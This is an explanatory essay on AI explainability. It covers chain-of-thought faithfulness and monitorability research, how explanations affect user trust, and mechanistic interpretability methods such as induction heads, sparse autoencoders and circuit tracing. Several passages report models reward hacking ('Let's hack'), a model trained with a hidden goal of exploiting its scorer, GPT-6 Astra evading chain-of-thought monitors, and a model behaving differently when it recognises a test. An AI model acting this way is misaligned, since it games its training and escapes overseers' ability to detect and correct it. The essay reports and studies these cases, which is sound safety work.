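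In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. Most chains had three to six sentences. The researchers cut each chain off before the first sentence and after each one, and asked the model to answer based on what was left. If the answer is the same without any reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

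The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

In a second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own at least one television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find the share of the whole population that own at least four. The model had originally multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chosen the right answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case the model's answer depended on the written steps, even though the question still gave the correct figure.

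Two further tests favoured the chain of thought. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit doesn't come just from the extra computation that a longer text allows. Rewording the reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, so the exact wording probably held no hidden information that helped the model.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, larger models depended on their reasoning less, and all the models depended on it less when the sums were easy. This suggests that as a model gets better at a task, its written reasoning becomes a worse guide to how it reaches its answers.

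But a model that can answer a question correctly without reasoning will usually give the same answer after reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* repeated the comparison on other models and objected that the measure may partly reflect accuracy. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, since it may give the real reasons for it. Showing that a model didn't need its written reasoning, as their test can, doesn't show that the reasoning was false.

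A model can also give a correct answer after writing steps that don't support it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that gives a triangle's third side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the final sum. The written steps never correct the error, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

In 2023, Qing Lyu and colleagues proposed having the model write a program and letting ordinary software run it, which guarantees that the written steps produce the answer. A lender could then check the exact formula used to refuse the applicant, but still wouldn't know why the model had written that formula rather than another. Young points out that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

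### Tasks that need written reasoning

In July 2025 about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a qualified defence of the chain of thought. The researchers accept that the chain is an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, but argue that it can still help people catch a model that is cheating or planning something harmful. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another language model that reads the chain, can predict a chosen property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is exploiting a flaw in a test.

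Korbak and colleagues base their main argument on the design of the transformer. While a transformer processes a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes it as a token and then reads it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a calculation with many more than 96 steps, each dependent on the one before, must pass through the text at some point. They think the most dangerous actions, such as sabotage that avoids detection, will probably require long reasoning of this kind.

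This argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that the text contains all of it or that people can understand it. For easier tasks, Korbak and colleagues rely on models' tendency to reason in writing even when they don't have to. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training task. The researchers warn, however, that models could stop writing out their reasoning on such tasks.

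METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested the argument about hard tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, chose maths problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer. If the model then got the problem right, it must have used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work, such as counting the 54 characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002 to get 4,056.

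In 21,272 runs where the clue was too hard for the model to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is easier to meet than Chen's, because a model that wrote out the calculation would pass even if it attributed the numbers to a dream. When METR required the model to mention the clue, models often failed even with difficult clues.

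METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and judge whether the model being tested had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It did about as well when the clue was trivial and the reasoning didn't mention it, probably because a hard problem solved without a real derivation looks suspicious.

A false-alarm rate of 3.8% can still be a problem if cheating is rare. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 100,000 runs. The monitor would catch about 99 of them but also flag nearly 3,800 of the other runs, so only about one flag in 39 would be correct. This is enough to select runs for closer inspection, but not to prove that any one of them involved cheating. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and acknowledges that this may have led them to mention the clues more often than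 usual.

Researchers have since tried to measure monitorability more directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores chains on whether a reader can follow them and whether they include the steps needed to reach the answer. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. But Chen's team found that chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes the claim that hard tasks make monitoring safe.

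*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. In the triangle example, the steps that found the third side were correct, and the model may have used them. This is a reasonable objection to treating every omission as deception. But an incomplete explanation doesn't help a refused applicant if it leaves out what decided the case.

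The argument from hard tasks doesn't help the applicant much either. A model can refuse a loan without writing any reasoning, so the text it does write need not include the real grounds. A monitor is also built to detect something specified in advance, such as cheating, whereas the applicant wants to know the reason, whatever it was.

### GPT-6 Astra and the future of readable reasoning

Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could easily lose this way of checking models. Training a model to keep its reasoning short or inoffensive may teach it to leave out information needed for monitoring. Rewarding only correct answers avoids that pressure, but enough of this training could make the reasoning drift away from readable English. New designs could also let models do more of their reasoning in internal vectors.

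OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. It evaded monitoring in some tests that told it to do so, though OpenAI found no evidence that it was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Most of the findings come from these adversarial tests, but monitorability also declined in standard evaluations, according to a passage from OpenAI's system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol overall. It still aims to keep chains of thought monitorable, but concludes that it also needs ways to check models without relying on them.

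Astra's design has worried several safety experts for a separate reason. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing any text. The experts were concerned less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

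### What fluent explanations do to trust

Many researchers already treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chain-of-thought models and found that 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, made a central claim that relied on the reasoning matching what the model computed. These counts are approximate because they used GPT-4o to classify the papers from excerpts.

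Explanations from language models also make ordinary users more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no and two-choice questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Some of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers generated the explanations with ChatGPT and recorded how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

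| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although people clicked on the sources only about a quarter of the time.

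Participants also couldn't tell good justifications from bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated Theta's justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Far fewer wanted to ask a follow-up question when the answer came with an explanation.

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those less. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Readers could catch this mistake because the explanation included both numbers, but they had no way to see an influence that the text left out, such as Turpin's pattern of answers. Kim and colleagues stress that explanations of this kind give reasons why the answer is correct and don't necessarily show how the model reached it.

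A longer explanation can by itself make people trust a language model's answer more. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read models' explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the models' usual explanations, people gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but the explanations didn't convey this.

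Steyvers and colleagues then studied explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When this wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged more accurately how reliable the answers were. Their own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate, since most people lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. But a statement of confidence has an advantage over a stated reason, because anyone with the right answers can check it by counting how often the model is correct when its explanation begins with "I am sure".

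## Reverse-engineering GPT-style models

A model's written reasoning can leave out what decided its answer, so some researchers try to work out the calculation from the network itself. They call this mechanistic interpretability, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes as an attempt to reverse-engineer a model's detailed computations. A probe shows only that a network's vectors contain some information, while mechanistic interpretability also aims to find out how the network produces that information and uses it.

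Researchers look for internal features and circuits inside a network. An internal feature is a direction in the network's vectors that responds to one recognisable thing, such as French text. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the idea, which is older than its name, to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 1986. It also says that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

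All of this requires the parameters, so outsiders can study only open models.

### How an induction head works

One of the best-understood circuits in language models completes repeated patterns. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the circuit predicts B. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, "Dursley" comes after "Mrs" twice. The next time "Mrs" appears, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley".

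It consists of two attention heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The vector for "Dursley" now includes the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. At the later "Mrs", a head in a higher layer computes a query that matches the keys of tokens that came after "Mrs". This is the induction head. It gives most of its attention to "Dursley".
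3. The induction head copies information about "Dursley" into the vector for the later "Mrs", and this raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

Suppose the model can attend to ten tokens, and the scaled dot product of query and key is 6 for "Dursley" and 0 for the other nine. The attention weight for "Dursley" is then e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 0.98.

The same rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training text. Researchers use this to find induction heads. They give a model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again, and check which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that followed the current one the first time.

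### Do induction heads explain learning from a prompt?

A prompt with solved examples, such as letters each labeled "complaint" or "not a complaint", also gives the model a pattern to continue. Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt, partly through looser versions that match similar tokens instead of identical ones.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training and measured how much better each predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The measure is a difference in logarithms, so 0.4 means the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed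 in the same period. Models with one layer, where no head can use another head's output, showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that a token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets a single layer form induction heads. In-context learning then improved in one-layer models too. In small models, removing the induction heads from a trained network greatly reduced in-context learning. Induction heads also explain why models became worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter" once the heads had formed. The models predicted "Dursley" instead, because it had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. For large models, however, the evidence was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, and some other ability that formed then could have been responsible.

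Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested larger models. In one task, Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, had to label sequences like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". With ten examples in the prompt, it was right 91.3% of the time. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads with average values. Accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above guessing, compared with 85.9% when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. Blocking only the attention that produces the copying lowered accuracy to 65.3%.

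A year later, Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reached a different conclusion. It compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". Adding that output while a model processes a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Some heads score highly as both types, so removing induction heads may also remove function vector heads.

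When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function vector heads, models with over a billion parameters did about as well on 19 tasks as they did with random heads removed. When they removed function vector heads but kept the strongest induction heads, the models did much worse. But induction heads generally mattered more in the larger models on the measure that Olsson's team had used, so researchers had been using "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

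*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same division in three more models. One of them, a looped transformer of the kind reported for GPT-6 Astra, relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. The importance of induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that two small models fell to chance on artificial token sequences without their induction heads.

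Everyone in this dispute accepts that induction heads exist and that they copy. The researchers described the circuit correctly in 2022 but may have attributed too much of the model's behaviour to it. Function vector heads also seem to be related to induction heads, since many of them were induction heads earlier in training.

### Tracing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model keeps a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the network three times:

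1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and let the network continue from there.

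The effect of that vector is

P("Seattle" with noise and one vector restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to almost zero and restoring one vector brings it back to 0.40, the vector's effect is about 0.40. The vector must contain much of the information the model uses to produce this answer.

The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring just the layer 15 vector for the subject's last token (here the end of "Needle") recovered 8.7 of them. Most of the effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes each token's vector separately after attention has combined information across tokens. Restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared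 with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers work like a table. They look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and attention later carries the result to where the model needs it. To test this, they changed the table. If k is the vector that represents the Space Needle inside one of these parts, W is the weight matrix it meets there, and v is an output that would make the model answer "Paris", they looked for a new matrix Ŵ such that

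Ŵk = v

while changing the results for other subjects as little as possible. The method, called ROME, produced the new answer for 99.8% of the facts in one test. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so this figure alone says little about whether the table exists. Meng and colleagues put more weight on a harder test, where ROME's changes carried over to reworded questions without spreading to other subjects.

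### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing works best where tracing locates a fact, as it should if tracing finds where the fact is stored. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Existing editing methods, which changed layers 4 to 9, worked well even though tracing located many of the facts in other layers.

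The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried edits that were more like tracing. When the goal was to make the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject, tracing helped predict success. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

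A likely reason is that an edit can override a fact without changing the part of the network it came from. Causal tracing may therefore correctly show how information moves through the network, but a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored where the edit was made. Similarly, if a lender found where its model represents "self-employed" and wanted to stop the model from penalizing applicants for it, changing that part might not be the best way to do so.

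### Why one neuron has several meanings

A circuit is easier to understand if each of its parts has a clear meaning, but many neurons don't seem to have one. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a network can represent more features than it has neurons through superposition, in which each feature gets a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n.

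"Toy Models of Superposition" trained tiny networks to store five features in a vector of two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

Rarity matters because false readings can be filtered out when only one feature is active. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the reading is 1 for that feature, cos 72° = 0.31 for its two neighbours, and cos 144° = −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting negative results to zero leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others.

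If features 1 and 3 are active together, each has a readout of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, has a readout of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. The same subtraction then leaves only feature 2, which was not active. Such errors do little harm if the features rarely occur together.

The two numbers in the vector also illustrate a mixed neuron. If feature 1 points along the first number, that number is 1 when feature 1 is active, 0.31 for either of its neighbours, and negative for the other two. Someone who studied only this number would find that it responds to three different features.

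Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition happens in their small networks but said it was very unclear how far this applies to real ones. Cammarata claims that most neurons in a newer model have one main function. If this holds up, superposition would be less of an obstacle than researchers have assumed.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions rather than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the internal vectors of a finished model. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out its two steps. An encoder turns a vector h into a much longer list of feature values z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them. A common version is

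z = max(0, Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training adjusts both steps to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second is a penalty of strength λ on the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose the vector h is (3, 4), λ is 0.1, and the decoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild h exactly with values of 3 and 4 for the first two directions, for a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Using only the third direction, with a value of 5, is better because the loss is 0.5. Lowering that value to 4.95 reduces the loss slightly further, to 0.4975, because the penalty drops to 0.495 and the error is only 0.0025. This method therefore tends to make features look a little weaker than they are. Training must also fix the length of the directions, or the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using longer directions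 and smaller values.

The example also shows how the method can mislead. Suppose (1, 0) stands for anger, (0, 1) for a refund, and (0.6, 0.8) for an angry demand for a refund. If the two often occur together, the autoencoder will favour the combined feature, even if the model handles anger and refunds separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change between training runs with different random starts.

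Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a one-layer transformer. They split its 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. Another early study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), describes the ambitious goal of producing a complete list of a model's features, which could guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

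### Descriptions by GPT-4, and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

People can't label millions of neurons or features by hand, so in 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons. The researchers showed GPT-4 some texts with a neuron's activation marked on every token and asked it for a description of the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and other texts, and asked it to predict the activations. The description scored higher the closer the predictions were to the real activations. A description like "words about music" would score badly if the neuron also responded to dates.

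Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. The score measures how well a description predicts when a neuron is active, not what the neuron does. Later in 2023, Jing Huang and colleagues tested these descriptions more strictly and found that even the ones GPT-4 had been most confident about were often wrong about when the neuron would activate. Changing those neurons also had little or none of the effect the descriptions implied.

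In May 2024 Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which about 12 million ever activated. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, Japanese text and photographs. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude described itself as the bridge. This is better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because it shows that the feature affects the output. Other features responded to errors in computer code, flattery and fraudulent emails.

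The list of features was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The autoencoders also accounted for only about two thirds of the variation in the vectors they were rebuilding. A guarantee that depends on listing every feature would need much better coverage.

### Tracing how a model names the capital of Texas

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method revealed how the model adds 36 and 59.

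The researchers trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the feed-forward parts of the network, using 30 million features in place of neurons. For a given prompt, they held the attention weights at the values the model had computed. The remaining connections between features were then simple sums, so software could calculate how much each feature contributed to every later one. The software drew the largest contributions as a graph from the prompt to the answer.

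In one example, Claude was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. The word "capital" activated features that make the model more likely to name a capital city, and these combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have worked out the answer in two steps while also relying partly on an association.

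To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude with California features from another prompt. Claude then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote "Texas". For this prompt, the explanation comes close to what a refused applicant would want from a lender: the facts the model used, how it combined them, and a test showing that changing one of them changes the answer.

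But the researchers got a satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. Understanding how the model processed a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. For a smaller model used to develop the method, the substitute network predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The graph for a single prompt includes corrections for the substitute's errors, but nobody can say what the corrections mean.

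Holding the attention weights fixed also leaves unexplained why the model attended to one word rather than another. For "Mrs Dursley", the graph could show that information about "Dursley" reached the later "Mrs", but not how the induction head picked out "Dursley". This is a serious gap when the input is a loan application of several pages, because much of explaining the decision is identifying which parts the model drew on.

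### Simpler methods often do better

In the same month, a team at Google DeepMind that included Neel Nanda reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal vectors. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of requests absent from its training data. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did worse, especially on the new kinds. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority as a result.

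Two benchmarks from early 2025 reached similar results. AxBench, led by Zhengxuan Wu and Aryaman Arora, tested ways of making a model talk about a chosen concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked better than every method that changed the model's vectors, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Simple methods, such as subtracting the average vector of one group of texts from that of another, also beat the autoencoders at detecting concepts. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets, including cases with little data or wrong labels, and found that probes using autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones.

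These tests mostly concern concepts the researchers had already chosen and had examples of. An autoencoder doesn't need such examples, so it might reveal something nobody was looking for, though someone would still have to notice it among millions of features.

### Is the programme misguided?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in a May 2025 essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that such systems can rarely be explained by a few mechanisms that a person could grasp. In their view, an explanation short enough to understand would have to leave out most of a model that takes up terabytes. They also point to a decade of methods, from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders, that attracted excitement and then disappointed.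 They would rather study patterns across many neurons from the top down, without expecting to explain each part.

A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had argued the opposite in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to an MRI scan that could reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and said Anthropic wanted interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. He feared this would be too late, because AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He asked other companies to assign more people to interpretability research and governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, partly because a larger American lead could allow more time for the research.

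Amodei's company does much of this research and has an interest in its reputation, but his argument is mostly about what is at stake, and an urgent need to understand a network doesn't make understanding it possible. Hendrycks and Hiscott have a strong case against a complete account of a large model, but a weaker one against partial accounts. The route through Texas is a small part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, yet it is understandable, and a prediction based on it came true. Doctors similarly use MRI scans without a full theory of the body.

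*Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly distinguishes ambitious interpretability, which aims at complete understanding, from pragmatic interpretability, which aims at methods that help with a particular safety task. It concludes that it is still unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests miss. Pragmatic work is best judged by comparing the new tool with the simplest alternative, as DeepMind did.

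### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to find. In November 2025 OpenAI described small transformers that it had trained on computer code. Nearly all their weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

In Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double quotation marks. OpenAI found a circuit of about a dozen parts that handles this. Two neurons in an early layer detect a quotation mark and its type. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, and the model outputs the matching mark. The model could still do the task with everything else removed, but not with the circuit removed. Across a set of such tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

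This is the closest anyone has come to an interpretable language model of the kind Rudin would accept, but it is a long way from a useful chatbot. The models are small, the tasks are simple, and training with so few connections takes far more computation to reach the same ability. The interpretable model for pneumonia patients, by contrast, gave up almost no accuracy.

### Audits and use by companies

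Anthropic has tested whether these methods help auditors find a problem they haven't been told about. In a study published in March 2025, it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders for some of their analysis. The fourth team could only chat with the model and failed. Because the successful teams also had the training data, the result doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

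A few months later, Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that it was being tested, which raised the question of whether it behaved well only for that reason. The researchers found internal representations related to this recognition, and when they suppressed them, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Reading the model's answers could not have settled the question, which is a reason not to rely on behavioural tests alone.

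In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. This research matters for explanations such as Claude's account of carrying the one, because if researchers could tell which internal states a model can report, they would also know which of its statements about itself not to trust.

Companies outside AI research have begun to use these methods too. In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire described a system for the Japanese internet company Rakuten that uses a language model's internal features to detect personal information in customers' messages. In the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability.

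A bank's monitor could raise an alarm whenever features related to ethnicity are active while a model assesses a loan. But those features might be active only because the application includes the person's name or place of birth. To find out whether they affected the decision, the bank would still have to change them and run the model again, as Anthropic did when it replaced Texas features with California ones.
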